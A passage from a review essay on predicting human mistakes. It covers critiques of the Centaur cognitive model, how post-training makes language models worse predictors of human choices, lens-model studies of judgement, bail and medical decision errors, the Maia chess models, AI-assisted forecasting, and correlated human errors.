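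Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. But they compared total reward and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how good the choices were at each point in the game. A simulated player can match people's average while choosing differently from them during the game.

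The third test examined real mistakes in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour, and notice when the rule changes. They sometimes stick to the old rule for too long or lose track of the right one. Centaur, which had no training on this test, made the same two kinds of error, but far more often than people do. A teacher or doctor who relied on the simulation would have expected people to perform much worse than they really do.

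The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

A separate criticism is that Centaur may not use information about the task at all. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, for example, and a model could exploit such patterns without using what the choices are about. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or substituted misleading instructions. Centaur kept much of its accuracy without the instructions, and they concluded that it does not properly understand them. Xie and Zhu similarly found that a record of past choices was often enough. Each team tested only four experiments, and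 an outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* noted that Centaur still did best with its full context, though he thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this objection much more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, the best of which matched a reproduction of Centaur on held-out participants. They then removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

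retention = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score of a random guess. A retention of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Without the instructions, average retention was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", retention fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26.

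So the critics were right that the instructions matter little, but wrong if they meant that past choices are generally enough, because the models depend heavily on what the participant saw and was told. Part of the drop may be a reaction to strange input, since no text in the training data had its details blanked out in this way. A second test avoids that problem. Oh and Gobet shuffled the past trials in the odd-one-out task, where the order carries no information, and the predictions barely changed. When they shuffled a task in which each question depends on the previous answer, the predictions changed a lot, as they should.

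The smaller models did much worse outside their training data. On new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best language model not trained on human choices. On eighteen new experiments, only three did. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones on familiar experiments, but considerably better on new ones.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that Centaur's simulations helped researchers discover a theory of human choice. However, the task was close to those in Centaur's training data, people got no feedback, and each trial was independent of the last. Those conditions are easier than the ones in which Namazova and colleagues saw Centaur fail.

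None of these tests shows that Centaur represents the steps in human reasoning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Oh and Gobet largely agree, but recommend using such models as a stand-in for E_best where no table of past answers is available, since the models predict nearly everything that is predictable in familiar experiments. A psychologist can then see how much a theory still fails to predict. This works only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, where psychologists need the help least.

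### How post-training changes the predictions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to be a helpful assistant, often using the kind of human ratings described earlier. Most people use only post-trained models, as do most researchers who simulate people with language models.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this is a good choice. They took 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, and compared how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. There were four kinds of game:

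- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round.
- In persuasion (3,180), a seller who may know the quality of a product recommends it, and a buyer decides whether to trust the seller. This repeats for 20 rounds.
- In negotiation (1,182), a buyer and a seller exchange price offers and can walk away to deal with someone else.
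- In the repeated matrix games (3,900), players choose between two actions for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma they can cooperate or betray each other, and in the battle of the sexes they want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game up to that point. They read off the probability it gave to each possible reply, such as "accept" or "reject", instead of having it write an answer. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation won. They dropped pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted replies, or in which both predicted poorly. That left 235 comparisons across the four kinds of game.

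Base models won 213 of them. Shapira and colleagues then ran the same contest on two simpler kinds of decision, and the result reversed:

| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
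| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The one-shot games came from a dataset of 2,416 games of twelve types, with about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models did better on all twelve types. The lottery data covered 1,001 problems.

Base models won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or the chat format that post-trained models expect. Changing the wording of the prompt also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3 when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do.

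Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias". Human raters reward replies that are cooperative, fair and sensible, so post-training pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of. In a single simple decision, people often make roughly the textbook choice. Over many rounds they bluff, bear grudges and punish one another, and a post-trained model gives these actions too little probability.

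The best support for this is in the multi-round games. In the first round, when the players have no history together, post-trained models won in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models won in the same three games by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The people and rules are the same in both comparisons, so differences between datasets can't explain the reversal. The reversal also counts against the idea that post-training simply damages the models, because damaged models should lose in the first round too.

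The headline ratio counts a narrow win as much as a large one. The 235 results are also not independent evidence, because related models were predicting the same decisions. Participants in these games played against language models, although most didn't know it. The study also covers only models whose developers have released the base version, which leaves out the leading commercial systems.

The result is also hard to apply to human error, because punishing an unfair partner may cost a player money but is a mistake only if money was all the player wanted. Preferring a lottery with a lower average payout is a clearer candidate for a mistake, and the post-trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people's choices being close to the norm, but they don't report how close the lottery choices were. The study therefore shows that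 post-training makes models worse at predicting how people respond to each other over time, but not that it makes them worse at predicting every kind of mistake.

In the successor to the Centaur study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a broader dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Across three model families, base models predicted these responses better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step.

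Overconfidence may be part of the reason, but post-training also seems to change which answer the models rate as most likely. If 60% of people choose A, an overconfident model that gives A a probability of 99% will score badly even though A is the most common choice. But Binz and colleagues found that the models' top answers were also right less often after post-training, which overconfidence alone would not explain.

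The difference was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that post-training then overwrites them with correct answers. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but it is plausible because many reasoning models are trained on problems where only the correct answer earns a reward. If the explanation is right, post-training would harm prediction most on the tasks where predicting human error is most useful.

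Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur was itself further trained on human choices, and the same study found that on tasks it had not seen, it predicted people better than its starting model did (by 0.28 standard deviations). This result is the best reply to the charge that Centaur merely memorised its experiments, though it doesn't address the problems with simulated participants. The effect of post-training seems to depend on whether it rewards correct and agreeable answers or the answers people actually give.

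### Do models expect people to be too rational?

If post-training favours correct answers, models may expect people to get things right. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported that models do expect this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. Shapira and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that language models predict textbook-rational behaviour more often than it occurs.

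This is probably still true of newer models. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Base models got better at predicting people with each generation, but the gap between them and their instruction-trained versions widened from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. They also cite earlier studies in which early language models showed human-like biases and later ones gave more rational answers. These findings fit the claim of over-rationality but don't prove it, because a model that has stopped making a mistake can still predict that people will make it.

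Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games give a more direct check, with mixed results. The rational benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average), but people's actual choices correlated with it more strongly still (0.62). In these games, then, post-training moved predictions towards both rational play and what people did, so a shift towards the rational answer isn't always a shift away from human behaviour. Models could still be over-rational in other tasks, and a low correlation can also come from poor predictions.

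Asking a model to imitate a pupil shows the problem. For example, a child might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so that 52 − 37 comes out as 25 instead of 15. To imitate this child, the model has to apply the faulty rule every time, even though its training has made the correct answer its most likely output. It also has to answer correctly on sums like 57 − 32, where the faulty rule gives the right answer.

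Binz and colleagues (2026) hope that one of the main uses will be simulating learners, so that teachers can try out lessons on them. They didn't test models on particular misconceptions, but they did give the models details about the person whose answers they had to predict, including age, education and any clinical diagnosis. These details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Telling a model that a pupil is eight years old may therefore do little to make it produce an eight-year-old's mistakes. Describing the pupil's faulty rule might work better, because it gives the model much more information than an age does.

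### How well people predict other people's mistakes

People face a similar difficulty, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Someone who knows how an event turned out finds it harder to judge what others believe about it. Young children show this in an extreme form. If they watch someone move a toy while another child is out of the room, they often say the other child will look for it in its new place.

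Adults usually pass that test, but Bio and Khemlani argue in *Naïve epistemics* that they still make systematic errors in keeping track of one another's beliefs, contrary to what many theories of communication assume. In their theory, people imagine situations and mentally tag each one with who knows or believes what. Keeping several situations in mind is hard, so people sometimes attach a tag to the wrong one and draw a false conclusion about what somebody knows. In their experiments, adults wrote or assembled their own conclusions and made systematic errors of the kinds the theory predicts.

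Their paper also gives an example of a mistake that is easy to underestimate. Given that if Olga is a client then she is a student, and that Olga is a client, nearly everyone accepts that Olga is a student. The reverse step is harder. Given that if Mia is a client then she is a student, and that Mia is not a student, it follows that Mia is not a client. In one study, people accepted conclusions of this form only 74% of the time, and people asked to supply the conclusion themselves often reply that nothing follows. Someone who sees the answer at once could expect everyone else to see it too.

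When people predict others, they have the advantage of being able to draw on their own reactions. Binz and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on an experiment in which participants predicted moves in four economic games. Participants did better when the moves came from people than when they came from an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% of its predictions correct for human players and 35% for artificial ones. People's own reactions should help them most in predicting mistakes they would also make, and least in predicting mistakes they have learned to avoid. The second case applies to an expert reviewing a beginner's work, and to a language model that has learned to give the correct answer.

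## What do we learn where both the right answer and the human answer can be predicted?

Even if we find it hard to imagine other people's mistakes, we can measure them by comparing a record of what people answered with a record of what was true. Psychologists have done this for decades with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. People often have to judge something they can't observe, such as how well an applicant will do at university, from cues such as test scores and past grades. The lens model treats the outcome and the judgement as functions of the same cues and compares the two functions.

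The comparison takes two regressions. One finds the weights on the cues that best predict the outcome, which makes it a simple outcome predictor. The other finds the weights that best predict what the person says, which makes it a simple judgement predictor. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) explain in *Determinants of linear judgment*, one equation connects the two regressions to the person's accuracy:

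r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a (achievement) is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes.
- R_e (predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions. It is the best accuracy that a weighted sum of the cues can reach.
- R_s (consistency) is the correlation between the person's judgements and the second regression's predictions. It falls when the person judges similar cases differently.
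- G (matching) is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It equals 1 if the person weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the person picks up something useful that the regressions miss, such as a cue nobody recorded.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts applicants' grades, with R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, although the cues would have allowed 0.80. If she applied her own weights with perfect consistency, she would reach 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Her wrong weights, which are a systematic error, therefore lower her accuracy by 0.08, and her inconsistency, which is mostly noise, lowers it by another 0.22. The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If we corrected her weights first, the reductions would be 0.06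 and 0.24.

The equation doesn't capture constant exaggeration, because exaggeration of that kind doesn't affect a correlation. If the tutor overestimated every applicant's grade by the same amount, r_a would not change. Eddy's doctors could overestimate the chance of cancer tenfold and still have a high r_a, as long as they gave higher figures to the patients at higher risk.

### Five decades of lens studies

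Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements in total. The tasks ranged from simple laboratory exercises with two cues to professional judgements made in the field. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

In the earlier set, people's average accuracy was 0.55. The cues would have allowed 0.79 on average, and people's own weights, applied consistently, would have given 0.64. On these averages, wrong weights lowered accuracy more (by 0.15) than inconsistency did (by 0.09), though the 0.09 is net of anything people gained from information outside the regressions. Results also varied a lot between tasks. Mean G was 0.81 but the median was 0.91, so people weighted the cues quite well in most tasks, and a minority of tasks with very poor weighting lowered the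 mean.

G seems to depend on the number of cues. It averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 versus 0.83), but they also faced less predictable tasks. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts weighted the cues about as well as novices and applied their weights more consistently. C was much higher in the experts' tasks (0.17 versus 0.03), which suggests that experts were using information the researchers hadn't recorded.

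In some studies of learning, experimenters told participants the outcome after each judgement. In others, they showed participants the weights they had been giving the cues, which is roughly what a judgement predictor could offer. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that either kind of feedback improved performance, but information about how the cues related to the outcome did improve it. People may therefore gain more from the outcome predictor than from an accurate description of their own habits, at least when that description is a list of weights.

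The gap between 0.55 and 0.64 also means that a model of a person can be more accurate than the person. Psychologists use the term bootstrapping for replacing a judge with a regression fitted to that judge's past judgements. The regression keeps the judge's wrong weights but applies them consistently. The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because a fair test requires cases that the regression wasn't fitted to. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) also criticise earlier reviews for not properly correcting for design flaws in the original studies.

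Still, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that bootstrapping beat human judges on average across 35 studies of realistic tasks. The review left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, since people rarely get either in real life. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems made the models' advantage larger, but the results varied widely between tasks. When 98 psychology graduate students predicted first-year grades from ten cues, the models of the students beat the students by 0.17. When five students estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, the models did worse than the students by 0.19. The inkblot judges may have used combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't represent.

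A regression fitted to the tutor's judgements would reveal her wrong weights but, like any judgement predictor that outputs one typical answer, it would miss her inconsistency, which caused most of her error in the worked example.

### When the decision hides the outcome

In a lens study, the researcher knows the outcome of every case, but in courts and hospitals the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a judge who jails a defendant until trial will never learn whether that defendant would have appeared in court if released.

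In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied judges' bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, then compared its ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

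To get around the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on some judges being much more lenient than others with similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then used the algorithm to choose which of those people to jail to match the stricter judges' jailing rate, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges. This avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it depends on the judges' caseloads being similar.

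The judges seem to have erred partly because they were inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and found that this "predicted judge" would have done better than the real ones. This repeats the bootstrapping result, and suggests that whatever made judges depart from their usual practice in a particular case, such as a defendant's manner in court, misled them more often than it helped.

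Emergency doctors face a similar decision about whether to test a patient for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used patients' records to predict what a test would find. They reported that doctors made mistakes in both directions, testing many patients whose predicted risk was very low and failing to test many whose predicted risk was high. The researchers could check some untested patients' outcomes indirectly, because people with a missed heart attack often return to hospital or die soon afterwards.

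Doctors order too many tests for some patients and too few for others, which helps narrow down the cause. A doctor who feared lawsuits or earned money from each test would order too many across the board, and one who wanted to save money would order too few. None of these motives easily explains both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to striking or typical symptoms, such as chest pain. This comes closer to an explanation than the bail study does, but it still describes which cues influence doctors too much or too little, and several kinds of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

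### When a disagreement counts as a mistake

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may know something the algorithm doesn't, or may want something different. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when researchers can rule out both possibilities. He assumes the judge predicts each defendant's risk of missing court from the case file and any private information, then jails those whose risk exceeds some limit. The limit reflects how bad she thinks it is to jail someone who would have appeared, compared with releasing someone who would not. If no combination of limit and private information could make her decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk, she is making systematic prediction mistakes.

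Without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can fail this test. If every detail of the case file may change her limit, a different limit for each type of defendant can explain any decision. And if the missing outcomes could be anything, perhaps everyone she jailed would have absconded and her private information was perfect. So the researcher needs two things:

1. Some characteristics in the file must affect only how risky the defendant is, and not how much the judge minds jailing that person. For example, a researcher might allow her limit to depend on a defendant's race but not on how often the defendant has missed court before.
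2. There must be informative bounds on how many jailed defendants would have failed to appear.

Comparing judges who see similar defendants can provide the bounds. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants with good records, and 18 of those 90 miss court. The 10 she jails might all have appeared or all have missed court, so between 18 and 28 of every 100 such defendants would miss court if released. A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100, and 9 of those 60 miss court. The 40 she jails must include between 9 and 19 who would have missed court, or at most 47.5% of those she jails.

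Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with bad records, and 55% of them miss court. If she correctly judged everyone she released to be below her limit, their average risk would be below it too, whatever private information she used. So her limit must be at least 55%. By the same reasoning, the people she jails must have an average risk above her limit, so her limit can't exceed 47.5%. No limit satisfies both conditions. She would have done better by jailing more people with bad records and fewer with good ones.

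Rambachan proves that this comparison is all there is to check for a broad class of preferences. Among defendants for whom the judge's limit should be the same, her decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs if and only if

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper bound in any jailed group

Rambachan applied the test to individual judges in New York City, using decisions from 2008 to 2013, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be much higher, because the test counts only judges whose decisions can't be explained in any other way that the assumptions allow. It could also be lower if the assumptions are wrong. A judge who is deliberately lenient towards people with long records would fail the test if the researcher assumed that records affect decisions only through risk. He therefore repeated the analysis with several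 sets of assumptions.

Rambachan's finding is more modest than the earlier bail study's but harder to dismiss, because it relies on weaker assumptions. As Rambachan reads it, the earlier study compared the pooled decisions of all judges with one algorithm, so it had to assume that judges share the same preferences, that these don't vary with the defendant, and that no judge has better private information than another.

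It also shows where the mistakes occur. The contradictions came from defendants at predictably low or predictably high risk, and the judges' beliefs varied too little between these two groups. In simulations, an algorithm that took over only those decisions did at least as well as the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20% on a measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people jailed. Replacing the judges entirely made the worst case up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing the two. So when a judge disagrees with the algorithm about defendants between these extremes, the judge may well have a good reason.

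Such good reasons look uncommon in a study of bail decisions made with an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges add useful information when they override a recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. A tool that flagged every override as an error would usually be right, but it would wrongly flag the judges whose overrides are most useful.

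None of this identifies the reasoning behind the mistakes. Rambachan's method can show that a judge's beliefs respond too weakly to risk, but he deliberately leaves open whether the judge overlooked part of the file, relied on a stereotype or did something else.

### Chess

Chess avoids most of these difficulties. Nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win, the whole position is on the board, and whichever move a player chooses, the evidence of whether it was good remains available. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked out the result of every possible line of play. The resulting endgame tables are a perfect outcome predictor, so a move that turns a win into a draw is indisputably a mistake.

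In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) compared people's moves with these tables. They tried to predict mistakes from the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position, measured for example by how many of the available moves would be mistakes. Difficulty was by far the best predictor. If the same holds elsewhere, a system may be able to find many human errors by identifying hard cases, even with little information about the person deciding.

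Most positions are too complex for such tables, so researchers use strong chess programs to approximate the right answer. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) examined whether such a program could also predict human moves if it were weakened. Chess websites routinely weaken programs to give people an even game, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the program looks. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, each with a different limit.

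The weakened versions did not model weaker players well. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was usually the best at predicting even a fairly weak player's moves, although it plays far better than that player. This makes sense because weak players still make many good moves, which a strong program also finds, while a weakened program makes bad moves that people wouldn't make. The researchers also tested Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and stopped its training early to get weaker versions. Leela matched human moves more often than the depth-limited Stockfish did, but each version predicted players at every skill level about equally well, so none of them captured how players at a particular level differ from the rest.

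McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which has a neural network similar to Leela's but learned from games between people on the website Lichess. They trained nine versions, each on players within a narrow range of ratings. They tested these on 10,000 games from each of nine rating ranges, excluding the opening moves and the fastest types of game, in which players often focus more on the clock than on the position. Maia predicted about half of the human moves correctly, much better than Stockfish or Leela, and each version was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from. Its successor Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes the players' ratings into account.

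Maia's design suggests that a good predictor may not have to reproduce human reasoning. Chess players think ahead, at least some of the time, but Maia predicts their moves without searching through future ones. It takes the position and the recent history of the game as input and outputs a move. The games were fairly quick, typically with 3 to 15 minutes per player, and the result fits the suspicion that recognising patterns is enough to predict quick judgements. However, Maia's network might do something equivalent to looking ahead internally.

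Predicting the most likely move is different from predicting a mistake, since a player who usually finds the right move will still sometimes blunder. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a serious mistake, as judged by Stockfish's evaluations. The network clearly outperformed simpler methods. They also took positions that hundreds of people had faced and predicted whether a substantial fraction of those players would make a mistake. Grouping players this way averages out much of the noise in individual moves, so the result depends more on how far the position itself misleads people.

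Together, Stockfish and Maia can predict the positions where a player of a given strength is likely to go wrong, and which wrong move the player is likely to make. A coach would also want to know whether the player overlooked the opponent's reply, misjudged an exchange of pieces or ran short of time, and the two programs can't determine that.

### Correcting forecasts by predicting their errors

If a system can predict a person's error, it should be possible to subtract that error from the person's answer. This has had mixed success in forecasting so far. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when people can improve their own forecasts by taking an AI's forecast into account.

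If the person knew exactly how accurate the AI was and how its errors related to their own, almost any new information in its forecast would help. People rarely know this, especially with new models or new kinds of question. Byun and Wilder looked for rules for using the AI's forecast that never make the person's own forecast worse on average, for any level of AI accuracy within some range. Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least a small positive correlation with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's.

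If the errors are positively correlated, the condition is much stricter. In a simple model with normally distributed errors, a safe improvement exists only if

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the truth and φ_H is the person's forecast. δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of variation in the person's forecasts that is unrelated to the truth. The more errors the AI and the person have in common, the better the AI's forecasts must be, or the worse the person's, before it is safe to combine them.

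Byun and Wilder then measured the errors of people and of GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. One dataset, ForecastBench, contains 7,383 human forecasts of real events. The other contains predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments from a programme called TESS. They also tried several prompts, including one that told the model to predict the human error and correct it, and one that asked for contrarian reasoning. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better, except in the column of correlations:

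| Dataset and prompt | Correlation between human and AI errors | AI forecast | Human forecast after the best adjustment | Human and AI combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, correct the human error | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, be contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS, ordinary prompt | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
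| TESS, correct the human error | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00524 | 0.00520 |
| TESS, be contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Asking the model to correct human errors made its own forecasts worse on ForecastBench and slightly better on TESS. With this prompt, the combined forecast did not improve on ForecastBench, and it improved less on TESS than with the ordinary prompt. The correlation became negative only with the contrarian prompt on TESS, and even then the combined forecast improved only a little.

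A much simpler correction, made without the AI, worked far better. The human forecasts initially had an error of 0.514 on ForecastBench and 0.0104 on TESS. Adjusting them to fit the outcomes as well as possible reduced the error by 70% on ForecastBench and by half on TESS. People's forecasts evidently contained a large, simple systematic error, such as being too extreme or too high, which could be removed using only a record of past forecasts and results, without modelling inference.

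The correlation of 0.963 is somewhat suspect. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasters who both say "about 50%" will have nearly the same error whatever happens. A high correlation can therefore mean that the events were hard to predict, not that people and GPT-5 reason alike. The errors are also puzzlingly large, since always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, about half that of the human forecasts. How the data were coded may have affected both sets of forecasts in the same way. The TESS figures don't have this problem, and they still show little benefit from asking a model to predict human mistakes.

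These experiments tested only prompts. A model trained on many pairs of human forecasts and outcomes might do better, as Maia did after training on human games. Byun and Wilder also conclude that researchers should look to training, rather than prompting, to produce AI forecasts that make up for human errors.

### How often people are wrong together

A common safeguard against one person's error is to ask several people. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong about the same case only 0.1% of the time. But human mistakes are often related, and Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how strongly in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*.

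The evidence comes from three large collections of human judgements with known answers. In the first, 2,571 people labelled 10,000 small photographs. In the second, 2,442 people judged which emotions actors were portraying in 7,442 clips. The third contains forecasts by 6,608 people on 497 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Three people were all wrong about the same photograph 39 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes were unrelated. For the clips and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7.

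Differences in difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 10 of every 100 photographs fool 80% of people and the other 90 fool nobody. The average person is then wrong 8% of the time. Three people would all be wrong on about 5% of photographs (0.1 × 0.8³), a hundred times the 0.05% (0.08³) expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In general, if p is the chance that a randomly chosen person gets a particular case wrong, the chance that three such people all get a case wrong is the average of p³ over the cases. This is at least as large as the cube of the average p.

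Choosing more accurate people reduces shared errors less than their individual accuracy would suggest. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Good forecasters avoid the mistakes that only some people make, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes are ones that nearly everyone makes. This is encouraging for a system that predicts human error, because errors that most people share are systematic. Such a system would also be most useful for these errors, because adding another reviewer does little to catch them.

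The forecasting data also provide rare evidence about what causes shared errors. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and placed some in teams whose members could see one another's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecasters' accuracy, Beaumaster and Schrater found that people with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Mistakes therefore seem to have spread through shared information rather than shared training. However, the assignment to teams may not have been random, so teammates may have made the same mistakes because they were already similar.

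Even the best records of human errors leave much of their cause unknown. When most people mislabel the same photograph, they may be unable to make out the object, or they may see it well enough but put it in the wrong category.

Sometimes the records don't settle whether people made a mistake. Beaumaster and Schrater also looked at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Players judged correctly whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time, but they would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. Judged by accuracy, their suspicion was an error, but it would have helped a player who lost more from believing one lie than from making six false accusations. The record shows how often the players were too suspicious, but not whether they overestimated how often others lie or knew the odds and preferred to be careful.

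## Could the same answers come from different errors, or from no error at all?

Even when we know a person's answer and the right one, several explanations for the mistake may fit. Suppose a doctor answers 90% to the mammogram problem, where the correct answer is about 7.8%. She may have ignored the prevalence, which amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test. That gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. Or she may have subtracted the 9.6% false-positive rate from 100%, which gives 90.4%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she says 90% either way.

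These are different mistakes. In the first case, she correctly combines the two figures about the test but leaves out how rare cancer is. In the second, she confuses the chance that a healthy woman tests negative with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. A reminder that cancer is rare might correct the first mistake, but probably not the second.

The two rules come apart when the sensitivity changes. If the test detects only 50% of cancers, the first rule gives 84% and the second still gives 90%. Two other simple rules give answers between 70% and 80%, the range that Eddy reported, and changing the figures can separate these too:

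| Rule | Original problem | Sensitivity 50% | Prevalence 10% | False-positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 8% | 5% | 48% | 3% |
| Ignore the prevalence | 89% | 84% | 89% | 73% |
| One minus the false-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Repeat the sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate | 70% | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Raising the prevalence to 10% doesn't help separate the four wrong rules, because none of them uses prevalence. Changing a case helps only if the rival explanations predict different answers to the new version.

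More answers to the original problem would help very little. If doctors round to the nearest ten, no number of answers can separate the first two wrong rules. If they gave unrounded figures with some random scatter, more answers would help, but the rules' predictions differ by only 1.1 percentage points in the original problem, compared with 6.5 when the sensitivity is 50%. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so the original problem would require more than 30 times as many. A judgement predictor trained on a million answers to nearly identical problems could be very accurate and still contain the wrong rule.

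Response times might also help show which rule a doctor used, since subtracting a number from one should take less time than dividing 0.80 by 0.896, but a slow doctor may just be careful. Researchers can ask doctors to think aloud, though people can misreport how they reached an answer. Changing the case might change how a doctor reasons, because a test that misses half of all cancers is so odd that she might start paying attention to figures she would normally skip.

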